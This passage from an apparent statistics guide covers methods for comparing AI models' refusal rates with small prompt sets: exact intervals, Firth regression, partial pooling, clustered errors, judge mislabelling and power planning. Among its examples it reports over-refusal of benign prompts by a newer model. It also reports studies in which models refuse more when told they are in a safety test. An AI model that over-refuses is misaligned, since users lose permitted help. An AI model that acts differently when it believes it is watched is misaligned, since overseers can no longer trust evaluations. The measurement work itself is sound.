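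The exact 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.1, where A's total would have a 2.5% probability of being 24 or more, to 27, where it would have a 2.5% probability of being 24 or fewer. The approximate Mantel-Haenszel interval runs from 1.4 to 24. The exact interval is wide because A's total can take only 17 values, from 12 to 28, and both limits count the full probability of the observed value. Counting it in full ensures coverage of at least 95%, but actual coverage is usually higher. A mid-p interval, which counts half that probability, runs from 1.3 to 22.

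The method assumes a common odds ratio and independent answers within each category. It suits data that fail the Mantel-Fleiss check. If A had reached the maximum of 28 refusals, the estimate would be infinite, but the interval would still have a useful lower limit.

### Firth's penalised logistic regression

If model A refuses every prompt, ordinary logistic regression has no finite best estimate, because the probability of the observed results keeps rising as A's estimated odds increase. Statisticians call this *separation*. David Firth's method, from 1993, maximises a different quantity:

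log-likelihood + ½ log |I|

The likelihood is the probability of the observed results, and |I| is the determinant of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the estimates. As a predicted rate approaches 0% or 100%, this determinant shrinks towards zero and its logarithm falls without limit. This fall outweighs the small remaining gain in likelihood, so the estimate stays finite.

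For a single two-by-two table, Firth's method is the same as the traditional correction of adding 0.5 to every count. With several categories and a common odds ratio, it adds less data than the traditional correction: the equivalent of one invented answer, half refusal and half compliance, for each parameter in the model. The running example has five intercepts and one odds ratio, so Firth's method adds the equivalent of six answers, while the traditional correction adds ten. Firth's method estimates an odds ratio of 4.6, compared with 3.5 from the traditional correction and 5.7 from ordinary logistic regression.

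A finite estimate can make the odds ratio seem better known than it is. Suppose that A has five refusals in five prompts and B has three in five. Firth's odds ratio is (5.5 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (3.5 ÷ 2.5) = 7.9, but adding a quarter to each count instead of a half would give 14.5. The penalty largely determines the size of the estimate because the data put no upper limit on the odds ratio.

The penalty also pulls predicted rates towards 50%, so it tends to overstate compliance when compliance is rare. A model that complied with none of 20 harmful prompts would have a predicted compliance rate of 0.5 ÷ 21 = 2.4%. A modification called FLIC adjusts the intercept afterwards so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* found that a Firth-based estimate with this modification was the only estimate compared that was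 biased when a true difference existed. Its intervals had coverage close to 95%, but it had little power in the smallest trials.

In the same simulations, separation occurred in up to about 30% of the trials with 30 or 60 patients when patient characteristics strongly predicted the outcome. R's standard routine reported a failure in only 0.0036% of all runs and otherwise returned a number, even when no finite best estimate existed, so an analyst should check for separation. Firth's method is most useful when separation occurs or when the analysis has to adjust for further variables, such as prompt length.

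### Partial pooling

A separate estimate for each category is usually too imprecise, while a single pooled estimate ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. For category k, the model is:

- log odds that B refuses = α_k
- log odds that A refuses = α_k + β_k
- α_k ~ Normal(μ, σ)
- β_k ~ Normal(β, τ)

The intercept α_k describes how readily B refuses prompts in category k, and β_k is the log odds ratio for that category. In the last two lines, the intercepts come from one normal distribution and the effects from another, each with its own mean and standard deviation. If τ is zero, every category has the same odds ratio. If τ is very large, the model hardly pools the effects.

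A category's own result gets a weight of approximately τ² ÷ (τ² + s²), where s is the standard error of its log odds ratio, and the average effect gets the rest. For the cybercrime odds ratio of 5, s is 1.37. If τ is 0.5, the category's own result gets a weight of 12%. With ten times as many prompts and the same refusal rates, the weight would be 57%.

The same principle applies to refusal rates, where a Beta distribution makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose that the average refusal rate across categories is 80%. The estimate for one category is (refusals + 0.8M) ÷ (prompts + M), where M is larger when the true rates are closer together. The table shows what happens to a category in which the model refused every prompt:

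| Standard deviation of true rates | M | Estimate after 5 of 5 | Estimate after 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | infinite | 80% | 80% |
| 9 points | 20 | 84% | 94% |
| 16 points | 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 28 points | 1 | 97% | 99.6% |

An analyst normally estimates the spread of true refusal rates from the data, but a few small categories contain little information about it. Suppose a model refuses 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 prompts in five categories of five prompts each. If the average true rate is fixed at 80%, these results are only three times as probable when the true rates are identical as when they have a standard deviation of 16 points. With 50 categories in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 70,000.

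In a Bayesian analysis, a *prior* describes which values of the spread the analyst considers plausible before seeing the results. The estimate for the 5-of-5 category is 83% if the analyst considers the four rows of the table equally plausible, and 90% if the analyst allows only the last two rows.

A prior that suits a large study can outweigh the data in a small one, which is a reason not to copy priors from larger studies. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a prior that puts the spread between domains at roughly 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Its first worked example has 1,257 coding tasks and 6,768 reasoning tasks, enough data to outweigh the prior, and the estimated success rates are 47% and 84%. If a refusal evaluation used a spread of 0.1 and an average rate of 80%, a category with five refusals out of five would have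 an estimate of about 80.2%, because the prior in effect assumes that the categories are alike.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared 153 novices working with or without language models on five laboratory tasks. A partial-pooling model, with only these five tasks to pool, estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other statistical models gave similar pooled estimates but different ones for individual tasks. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the planned tests proved inconclusive, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

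Pooling is more plausible if models that refuse one kind of harm also tend to refuse others. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations to prompts in 18 harm categories. In the main data set, one underlying factor accounted for over seven times as much variation as the next. In a second data set the ratio was 3.3, barely above the paper's threshold of 3. The finding supports using shared information about overall refusal rates, but it doesn't establish that the gap between two particular models is the same in every category.

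Independent priors do not share information in this way. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each prompt its own Beta prior, which they update with repeated answers to that prompt. They chose independence for simplicity. Applied to many small categories, independent uniform priors can give badly wrong estimates. If a model refuses five of five prompts in each of 50 categories, every category's estimate is 6 ÷ 7 = 86%, and so is their average, although the model refused all 250 prompts. Partial pooling would raise each estimate, because the other categories show that the model nearly always refuses.

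### A fixed set of prompts or a wider population

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in a test, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included.

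If A and B always give the same answer to the same prompt, A's refusal rate on the 30 prompts in the running example is exactly 80% and B's is exactly 53%, so neither rate needs a confidence interval. Evaluators need an interval when they generalize to other harmful prompts, and they must then assume that the 30 resemble a random sample of those prompts. Evaluators often choose prompts by hand or filter them for difficulty, so this assumption may be more doubtful than the choice of formula.

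Keller and colleagues recommend considering *generalised linear mixed models* for estimating generalised accuracy, which is a language model's accuracy across the wider population of questions that a benchmark samples. In these regression models, some quantities, such as the difficulty of each question, come from a shared distribution, as the category effects do in partial pooling. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the intervals for generalised accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions. Two language models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not in the wider population.

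According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which the analyst can check. With 22 models, each question has many answers from which to estimate its difficulty. In the running example, each prompt has only two answers, so the results would depend heavily on the assumed distribution of difficulty.

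An evaluator should also decide whether to treat the categories as a sample from a larger set. Prompts about fraud may represent many other fraud requests, but evaluators usually include fraud and violence because they care about those categories in particular. The natural target is then the average over the five categories, and the interval doesn't have to allow for other categories the evaluator might have chosen.

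### Beta-binomial models for very few groups

A beta-binomial model assumes that each model's true refusal rate varies between categories according to a Beta distribution. The simplest version has three parameters: an average rate for each of the two models and one correlation that describes how alike the outcomes within a category are. It keeps categories in which both models always refuse, but it does not use the fact that A's and B's fraud results come from the same category.

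Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, tested beta-binomial models for combining a few medical studies. They simulated sets of two, three, four, five and ten studies. For each set size, they generated 10,000 data sets with a true average effect and 10,000 without one. They took the study sizes and event rates from published reviews, and the median study had 102 participants.

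With two studies, every method with adequate coverage had a power of 5% or less. The highest power among these methods was 21% with three or four studies and stayed below 40% with ten. When there was no true average effect, the beta-binomial intervals had coverage of at least 95% throughout, while coverage for the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio never exceeded 81.6%. A mixed model with random intercepts and effects had coverage of at most 85.7% and produced no usable result in 15% to 31% of runs.

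The low coverage of the Mantel-Haenszel interval in the simulation is less of a concern for harm categories. The true effects varied between studies, and intervals were counted as correct only if they contained the average effect over all possible studies, whereas an evaluator may want only the average over five chosen categories. The studies were also much larger than a category of 12 answers, so variation between them mattered more relative to chance variation within them.

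The simulation also suited the beta-binomial model better than refusal data do. All the studies in a set had the same true event rate in their control groups, so ignoring which groups came from the same study did little harm. In the running example, by contrast, B's refusal rates range from 17% to 100%. A beta-binomial model compares the odds of the two average rates, so its odds ratio would be closer to the 3.5 from the totals than to the pooled 5.8. Felsch and colleagues recommend checking the result with a method that keeps the two groups in each study together.

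### For and against Bayesian methods

Luettgau and colleagues argue that Bayesian partial pooling gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per group. They also see no need for a separate correction for multiple comparisons, because a single model estimates all the categories at once. However, the model's protection against false alarms depends on the prior, and unlike Holm's correction, it does not guarantee a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm.

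A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that two models have similar refusal rates. Models A and B both refused all six violence prompts. With independent uniform priors, the probability that their true refusal rates are within ten percentage points of each other is only 55%. Luettgau and colleagues propose a simpler rule, which treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe in small samples. It would count A and B as equivalent on violence because their intervals are identical, even though the evidence is weak. It is better to choose a margin, such as ten points, and report the probability that the difference is smaller.

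The usual objection is that the prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a stated prior is open to criticism, and they recommend simulating data from it to check that its predictions are reasonable. This is a good answer when there are enough data to correct a poor prior. Five categories of five prompts often don't provide enough, so the evaluator should repeat the analysis with at least one other prior on the spread and report all the results.

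A Bayesian method may have no advantage for a simple comparison of two models. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and compared intervals for the difference between two models on the same items. A frequentist interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed, controlled false alarms better and ran much faster. For ratings on a scale, however, Arawjo's software uses a Bayesian interval because it performed well.

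The Bonett-Price calculation adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of pairs. In the running example, the adjusted shares are 11/32 and 3/32. Their difference is 25 points, with a standard error of √((14/32 − (8/32)²) ÷ 32) = 10.8 points, so the interval runs from 4 to 46 points. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report them for the 30 prompts together but not for any of the five categories. Bayesian methods are therefore more useful for the separate categories than for the overall comparison, if the evaluator shows how much the prior affects the results.

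### Matching the estimator to the data

| Data situation | Suitable estimator | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Both models answered the same prompts | Paired risk difference with a Bonett-Price interval | 27 points (4 to 46) |
| Models answered different prompts in the same categories, at least two each per category | Mantel-Haenszel risk difference | 27 points (6 to 48) |
| Several small categories with similar odds ratios | Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio | 5.8 (1.4 to 24) |
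| One outcome is very rare, or the interval must have guaranteed coverage | Exact conditional odds ratio | 4.9 (1.1 to 27) |
| Separation, or further variables to adjust for | Firth's logistic regression | 4.6 |
| Each category needs its own estimate | Partial pooling with at least two priors on the spread | Depends strongly on the prior |
| Many models tested, and conclusions must extend to new prompts | Mixed model with an effect for each prompt | Unsuitable, with only two models |
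| Very few groups with similar underlying rates | Beta-binomial model | Unsuitable, since refusal rates differ widely |

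## Repeated answers, related prompts and judge errors

An evaluator who has only five fraud prompts might send each one to the model ten times. Suppose the model refuses the five prompts 10, 10, 10, 9 and 1 times. That makes 40 refusals in 50 answers, and Wilson's method gives an interval from 67% to 89%, the same as it would for 50 different prompts. But the model responds in nearly the same way each time it receives a given prompt. A sixth fraud prompt could turn out like the first four or like the fifth, and the 45 extra answers provide very little information about which is more likely.

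### The design effect

The ten answers to one prompt form a *cluster*, a set of outcomes that are not independent. The *within-prompt correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike they are, as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is 1 if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and 0 if answers to one prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts. For a model that refuses half its prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, ρ is 0.81.

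The effect on precision follows from adding up m answers to one prompt, each with variance σ². The variance of the sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

(σ² ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the *design effect*, how many times larger clustering makes the variance. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.8, it is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 50 answers count as 50 ÷ 8.2, or about six, independent answers. The fraud prompts are close to this case, since their counts give an estimated correlation of 0.79. For six independent answers, Wilson's method gives an interval from about 41% to 96%.

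Further repeats barely help. With 100 answers per prompt, the 500 answers would still count as only 6.2 independent answers, and the figure could not exceed 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 with any number of repeats.

Repeats do help if the evaluator cares only about these five prompts. The standard error depends on the question:

| Target | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The model's average refusal rate on these five prompts | 2.8 points |
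| The model's refusal rate on similar fraud prompts | 17.6 points |
| Neither (all 50 answers treated as independent) | 5.7 points |

Kher and colleagues used repeated answers for the first purpose, testing GPT-4o mini on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench. The model refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time. But they estimated a 0.9 probability that it refuses at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. A single run would record one failure on that prompt, which wouldn't show whether the model fails on it rarely or nearly always.

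They also tested a way to reduce the number of answers needed, by assigning each new answer to the prompt where it should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. On three other benchmarks, this cut the number of answers by more than 40%. On JailbreakBench, it had no clear advantage when the aim was to count prompts with a refusal rate above 95%, because nearly all the prompts behaved alike. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the best version needed at least 54% fewer answers.

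### Analysing repeated answers

The simplest remedy is to reduce each prompt to one number, its refusal share. The shares for the fraud prompts are 100%, 100%, 100%, 90% and 10%, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 39 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 17.6 points. With only five numbers the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 31% to 129%. The limit above 100% shows that the bell curve fits badly, but the width fairly reflects how little five prompts can establish. To compare two models, the evaluator subtracts B's share from A's on each prompt and analyses the differences.

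An evaluator can instead give each prompt a single label, for example by majority vote, and apply the exact paired test. The rule for combining answers can change the result. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* collected two answers per prompt in a pilot and counted a prompt as unsafe if either answer was. In one group of 53 requests to Gemini, the discordant pairs split 8 to 1, a gap of 13.2 percentage points with a p-value of 0.039. The gap was 5.7 points using only the first answers and 11.3 using only the second. Evaluators should choose the rule before they see any answers.

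A third option is a *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws prompts at random, each with all its answers, and recalculates the result. Clustered standard errors serve a similar purpose in a regression, and a mixed model includes a separate effect for each prompt.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, sent 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests to four models in six languages, with five introductions, and collected 47,880 answers. Telling the models that they were in a safety test raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points. Each request produced 120 answers, so the researchers clustered the standard errors by request in their regressions. The p-values for the harmful set are therefore based on 199 clusters rather than almost 24,000 independent answers.

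### Too few clusters

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. The method estimates the variation between prompts from the prompts in the sample, and five prompts give an imprecise estimate. The estimate also tends to be too low, because the observed shares lie closer to their own average than to the true one. Without a correction, the formula in effect divides by five instead of four, and software often uses a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.78. For the fraud prompts, these two errors shorten the interval by more than a third.

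The cluster bootstrap has the same weakness. A third of the resamples leave out the fifth prompt, and the interval's lower limit is about 44% instead of 31%.

The problem also affects different prompts that share a source, such as requests made by filling in one template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on school mathematics problems generated from templates by varying the names and numbers. Every test set had 100 problems, and only the number of templates changed. The coverage figures are for 95% intervals.

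| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, assuming independence | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, even though the true spread more than tripled. Resampling whole templates corrected most of this error with 20 templates but not with ten. On a set of programming tasks from different code repositories, resampling repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, because every resample of a single repository is identical.

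Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier evaluations, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates with ten variants each, a correlation of 0.74 gives a factor of 2.8. This correction brought coverage on the concentrated mathematics sets to between 93% and 98%. However, the correlation differs between models, so a value estimated from other data is only a guide. Nobody has published a similar check on refusal data to show what correlations to expect there.

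Harm categories do not need this treatment if the evaluator fixes the number of prompts in each. In another of Qiu's tests, the groups were combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals had 58% coverage when the mix of groups varied between test sets, but 99% when it stayed the same.

### One odds ratio with two intervals

*RefusalBench* has several layers of clustering. Its 141 prompts form 47 matched triples across eight subdomains of protein design, with three to nine triples in each subdomain. The prompts in each triple set the same task for different targets. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. In May 2026, the researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models and obtained 13,389 labelled answers.

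Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Anthropic's four models refused far more often than the average of the others:

| Prompts | Anthropic models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 43.8% | 12.9% |
| Borderline | 93.1% | 16.5% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 25.2% |

The researchers summarised this gap with a logistic regression on 18 of the models, adjusted for subdomain and risk level. The odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models, with a 95% interval of 14.6 to 30.3 when clustering by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 when clustering by model. Clustering by model gives the log odds ratio about 13 times as much variance as clustering by prompt does.

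Clustering by prompt treats the 18 models as fixed and estimates how much the odds ratio might change with a new set of similar prompts. That suits a biologist who is choosing among these models. Clustering by model treats the prompts as fixed and estimates how much the odds ratio might change with other models, which suits a claim about Anthropic's models in general, including future ones. RefusalBench favors the wider interval, from clustering by model, because whether a model comes from Anthropic is a property of the model, not the prompt. It also reports about three times as much variation between models as between prompts.

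Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. Only four of the 18 models are Anthropic's, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had the same majority label on all 141 prompts. Judges attributed 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models to safety policy, which the researchers consider consistent with a shared filter. If one filter produced most of these refusals, the four models amount to little more than one cluster.

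The researchers originally justified clustering by prompt alone on the grounds that the correlation within prompts was only about 0.022. But each prompt had 90 answers in the regression, so even that correlation gives a design effect of 1 + 89 × 0.022, or about 3. The correlation is low because it pools models with very different refusal rates. Within one model, answers to the same prompt are much more alike.

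The comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with its successor, Opus 4.7, shows this. By majority vote, the newer model refused 23 prompts that the older one had answered, and answered none that the older one had refused. The change was mostly over-refusal, since 21 of the 23 prompts were benign. Counted answer by answer, the split was 112 to 1, because nearly all five answers changed on each of the 23 prompts. Both counts are very strong evidence of a difference, but in a smaller evaluation, counting answers instead of prompts could change the conclusion. If all five answers to each of four prompts changed in the same direction, the split of 20 to 0 would have an exact p-value of 0.000002, while the correct split of 4 to 0 has one of 0.125.

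Some of the published intervals have this fault. Anthropic's models refused every benign prompt in the smallest subdomain, and the reported Wilson interval runs from 94% to 100%. That interval assumes 60 independent answers, but the 60 came from four models answering three prompts five times each. Counting each prompt once, three refusals out of three would give an interval from 44% to 100%. The researchers do treat results for this subdomain as exploratory.

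### Twenty items and several p-values

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a pilot in which the results that are significant depend on the choice of analysis. They wrote 20 requests in two wordings each and presented every wording as part of a safety evaluation, as coming from a live user, and on its own. They collected seven answers per model for each combination, so each model produced 840 answers from 20 items.

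One model, OLMo-3-Instruct, gave harmful answers 10 times in 280 under the evaluation framing and 20 times in 280 under the live-user framing. There are at least three ways to test this difference:

| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| All 560 answers treated as independent | 0.06 |
| One difference per item (Wilcoxon signed-rank test) | 0.024 |
| Regression with standard errors clustered by item | 0.175 |

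The item-level test depends mainly on the direction of each item's change. Six items had fewer harmful answers under the evaluation framing, none had more, and 14 were tied. The exact p-value for six changes in the same direction is 2 ÷ 64 = 0.031, so the published 0.024 must come from an approximation. The regression depends more on the size of the changes, and one item accounted for 29 of the model's 48 harmful answers across the three framings. A result that depends so heavily on one item has a large clustered standard error.

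Burnat and Davidson also tested whether safety and instruction training had changed the effect of the evaluation framing on harmful answers, by comparing OLMo-3-Instruct with its base model. The p-value was 0.025 with clustered standard errors and 0.18 when they resampled whole items. They treat the first as the main result because some resamples contained almost no harmful answers, which made the standard error unstable. The direction was the same in 99.5% of resamples, which is reasonable support for it, but 20 items are too few for either p-value to be conclusive. They plan a study with 480 items.

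### One wrong label

All of these methods assume that the labels are right. In the running example, A alone refused ten prompts and B alone refused two, and a single error can change whether that result counts as significant:

| Labelling error | Only A refused | Only B refused | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| One wrong label in a pair that only A refused | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
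| One wrong label that hid a refusal by B alone | 10 | 3 | 0.092 |
| Two wrong labels in one pair, which reverse it | 9 | 3 | 0.146 |

Correcting a single wrong label would raise the p-value above 0.05 for 38 of the 60 labels in the example and lower it for the other 22. A judge that is right 97% of the time makes an average of 1.8 errors in 60 labels and has an 84% chance of making at least one.

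Judge errors that are equally common for both models tend to shrink the measured difference between them. If a judge mislabels 10% of refusals and 10% of answers, a true gap of 27 percentage points shrinks to about 22. Errors that affect one model more than the other can create a false gap. Suppose both models refuse 80% of prompts, but B's refusals are long and polite, and the judge labels a tenth of them as answers. B's measured refusal rate would then be 72%, and adding more prompts would make this false gap of eight points look more certain.

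Judge errors also cluster by prompt. Garg and colleagues had native speakers check 320 of the judge's labels in each of five Indian languages, covering 16 prompts per language. In Telugu, the reviewer disagreed with 68 labels, and four prompts accounted for 46 of them. In every case, the judge had labelled an answer as a refusal. Because of this clustering, an error rate calculated from these labels is less precise than one calculated from 320 independent labels.

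A second judge may not resolve the problem, because it may define a harmful answer differently. Burnat and Davidson relabelled all 5,040 answers from six models with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. For five of the six models, agreement with the first judge ranged from slight to worse than chance. The first judge flagged answers that helped with the harmful task, while Llama Guard also flagged refusals that mentioned it. With the first judge's labels, three models differed significantly from OLMo-3-Instruct in how the evaluation framing affected harmful answers, but only one did with Llama Guard's labels.

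### When real changes are rare

When real changes are rarer, labelling errors account for a larger share of apparent changes. In the first part of Kadadekar's study of batching (processing several requests together), safety labels from an automatic scorer changed in 0.51% of cases. Labels on ordinary knowledge questions changed in only 0.14%, so batching seemed to affect safety more.

One reviewer then read 63 candidate changes and judged 17 to be real. Most of the rest were artefacts of the scoring, such as a refusal worded differently. This lowered the estimated rate of real changes to about 0.16%. The review could remove false changes but not find real ones that the scorer had missed, and no second reviewer checked the decisions. When Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models, safety labels changed about as often as other labels.

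A further experiment suggests that some of the changes were real. Kadadekar reran 55 of the cases in which a score had changed. Of these, 22 labels changed again with the standard server software, but none changed with a setting designed to make each answer independent of the rest of the batch.

Although the discordant pairs determine the result of a paired comparison, rechecking only those pairs has the same one-sided effect as the batching review, because some pairs judged concordant may really be discordant. With 60 answers, a person can read all of them, preferably without knowing which model wrote each one.

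### Correcting a judge with human labels

For larger evaluations, a person can label a random subset, and the evaluator can use it to correct the judge's result. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, the corrected refusal rate is:

judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled subset

Suppose a judge labels 160 of 200 answers (80%) as refusals, and a person labels a random sample of 40 of the 200. The judge found 33 refusals in the sample. The person rejects four of those but adds one that the judge missed, for a total of 30. The correction is (30 − 33) ÷ 40 = −7.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 72.5%.

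The judge's labels alone would give a narrow interval, from 74% to 85%, that excludes the corrected estimate. The human labels remove the bias, and adding the judge's other 160 labels lowers the standard error from seven points with the 40 human labels alone to about six.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies this correction to confidence intervals and to nine common tests. It also sets the judge's weight, from none for a useless judge to full weight for an accurate one. In simulations, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels when the squared correlation between judge and human was 0.4. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

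Researchers often skip the correction if the judge agrees well with people, but Arawjo found in simulations that this is unsafe. With yes-or-no labels, better agreement reduced the excess false positives but did not eliminate them. With ratings on a scale, false positives were most common at values between 0.80 and 0.90 on several measures of agreement, a range researchers usually describe as almost perfect. An agreement score averages over all answers, so it can be high even when the remaining errors favour one model.

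The correction requires human labels on a random subset of the answers. Labeling only the answers that look doubtful would make the judge seem worse than it is. The labels should also cover as many prompts as possible, because 40 labels on answers to four prompts would be little help in estimating the judge's errors on other prompts. The package needs at least 15 human labels and 50 judged items, and it cannot yet combine the correction with repeated answers to the same prompt. The running example has only 30 prompts, too few for the package, so the evaluator should label all 60 answers by hand.

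## Deciding how many prompts to use and what to report

The paired test depends only on the discordant pairs, so an evaluator can calculate the minimum number needed for a significant result before sending any prompts. If five pairs are discordant and the same model refuses in all five, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With six such pairs, it is 0.031. The exact test therefore needs at least six discordant pairs to reach p < 0.05, even in an evaluation with a thousand prompts. The mid-p version needs at least five.

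With more discordant pairs, a few can go the other way:

| Discordant pairs | Most that can go the other way with an exact p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 0 |
| 9 to 11 | 1 |
| 12 to 14 | 2 |
| 15 or 16 | 3 |
| 17 to 19 | 4 |
| 20 to 22 | 5 |

### From disagreements to prompts

Suppose an evaluator plans a larger comparison of A and B and expects them to disagree on 20% of prompts, with only A refusing 15% and only B refusing 5%. The gap is 10 percentage points. *Power* is the chance of a significant result if the assumed difference is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of prompts needed is approximately

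n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² ÷ g²

where d is the discordance rate and g is the gap, both as proportions. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here n = (0.877 + 0.366)² ÷ 0.01, or about 155 prompts, which is 31 in each of the five categories. The mid-p test needs about this many and the exact test about 20 more.

A single category with 31 prompts and the same expected rates should produce about six discordant pairs, which rarely split unevenly enough to be significant. Adding up the probabilities of every significant split gives a power of only 18% with the mid-p test and 11% with the exact test. That single category would need all 155 prompts to reach 80% power.

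| Aim, with 80% power for a 10-point gap | Prompts per category | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the models over all five categories | 31 | 155 |
| Test each category without a correction | 155 | 775 |
| Test each category at Holm's strictest threshold (0.01) | 231 | 1,155 |

The free program G*Power does the exact version of this calculation. As *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains, the user selects the McNemar test and enters the odds ratio (here 15 ÷ 5 = 3) and the proportion of discordant pairs (0.2).

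The planning values should come from earlier per-prompt records or from the smallest gap that would change a decision. The gap observed in a small significant result is a poor guide. In the running example, A and B disagreed on 40% of the prompts, with a gap of 27 points, and from these values the formula gives only 42 prompts. But with 12 discordant pairs out of 30, a split must be at least as extreme as 10 to 2 to be significant, so any significant result would show a gap of at least 27 points, even if the true gap were 10. Fagerland and colleagues also warn against planning from their published averages for the number of pairs needed, because power depends heavily on the rates in each study.

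### The minimum detectable effect

Often the number of prompts is already fixed, for example by an existing test suite. The evaluator can then ask what size of gap the suite could reliably detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, published in May 2026, propose stating this *minimum detectable effect* before the evaluation. They wrote for researchers who compress a model by storing its weights in four bits and want to know whether its accuracy suffers, but the calculation suits any two conditions tested on the same items. For 80% power and a 0.05 threshold, the minimum detectable effect is at most

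2.80 × √(d ÷ n)

With a discordance rate of 10%, this is 8.9 percentage points for 100 items and 4.0 for 500. Turned around, the formula gives the number of pairs needed:

| Discordance rate | To detect 1 point | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 436 | 157 |
| 10% | 7,840 | 871 | 314 |
| 20% | 15,680 | 1,742 | 627 |

For the category of 31 prompts above, the formula gives a gap of 22 points, but the gap cannot exceed the discordance rate (the share of prompts on which the models disagree), which is 20%. Even if A refused in every disagreement, the mid-p test would have only 77% power.

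An observed gap can be significant even when it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. In the running example, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × √(0.4 ÷ 30), or 32 points, yet the observed gap of 27 points was significant. An evaluation of that size would still fail to detect a true gap of 27 points fairly often. When a gap below the minimum detectable effect is not significant, Zhuang and colleagues advise against calling it "small", since the evaluation might have failed to detect a larger one too.

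Zhuang and colleagues' own audit shows why the discordance rate matters. Across 16 comparisons of 500 questions each, the largest change in accuracy was 3.2 points. That change is below the detectable effect if the two versions disagree on 10% of questions, but above it if they disagree on 5%. They had not kept the result for each question, so they could neither measure the rate nor run McNemar's test.

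They offer a five-line template for stating the plan in advance:

1. The set of items that the estimate covers.
2. The significance threshold and the power.
3. The highest discordance rate expected, with a reason.
4. The resulting minimum detectable effect.
5. A commitment to keep every item's result and report both discordant counts.

If the upper limit of a Wilson interval for the observed discordance rate exceeds the assumed rate, the evaluator recalculates the effect using that limit. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and Zhuang and colleagues recommend an exact or mid-p test when there are few pairs.

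### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluation that collects 150 answers per model could use 150 prompts answered once or 30 prompts answered five times. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.8, the second option has a design effect of 4.2, meaning that the variance of the average is 4.2 times as large. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) includes a derivation showing that, for any fixed number of answers, one answer per prompt is best.

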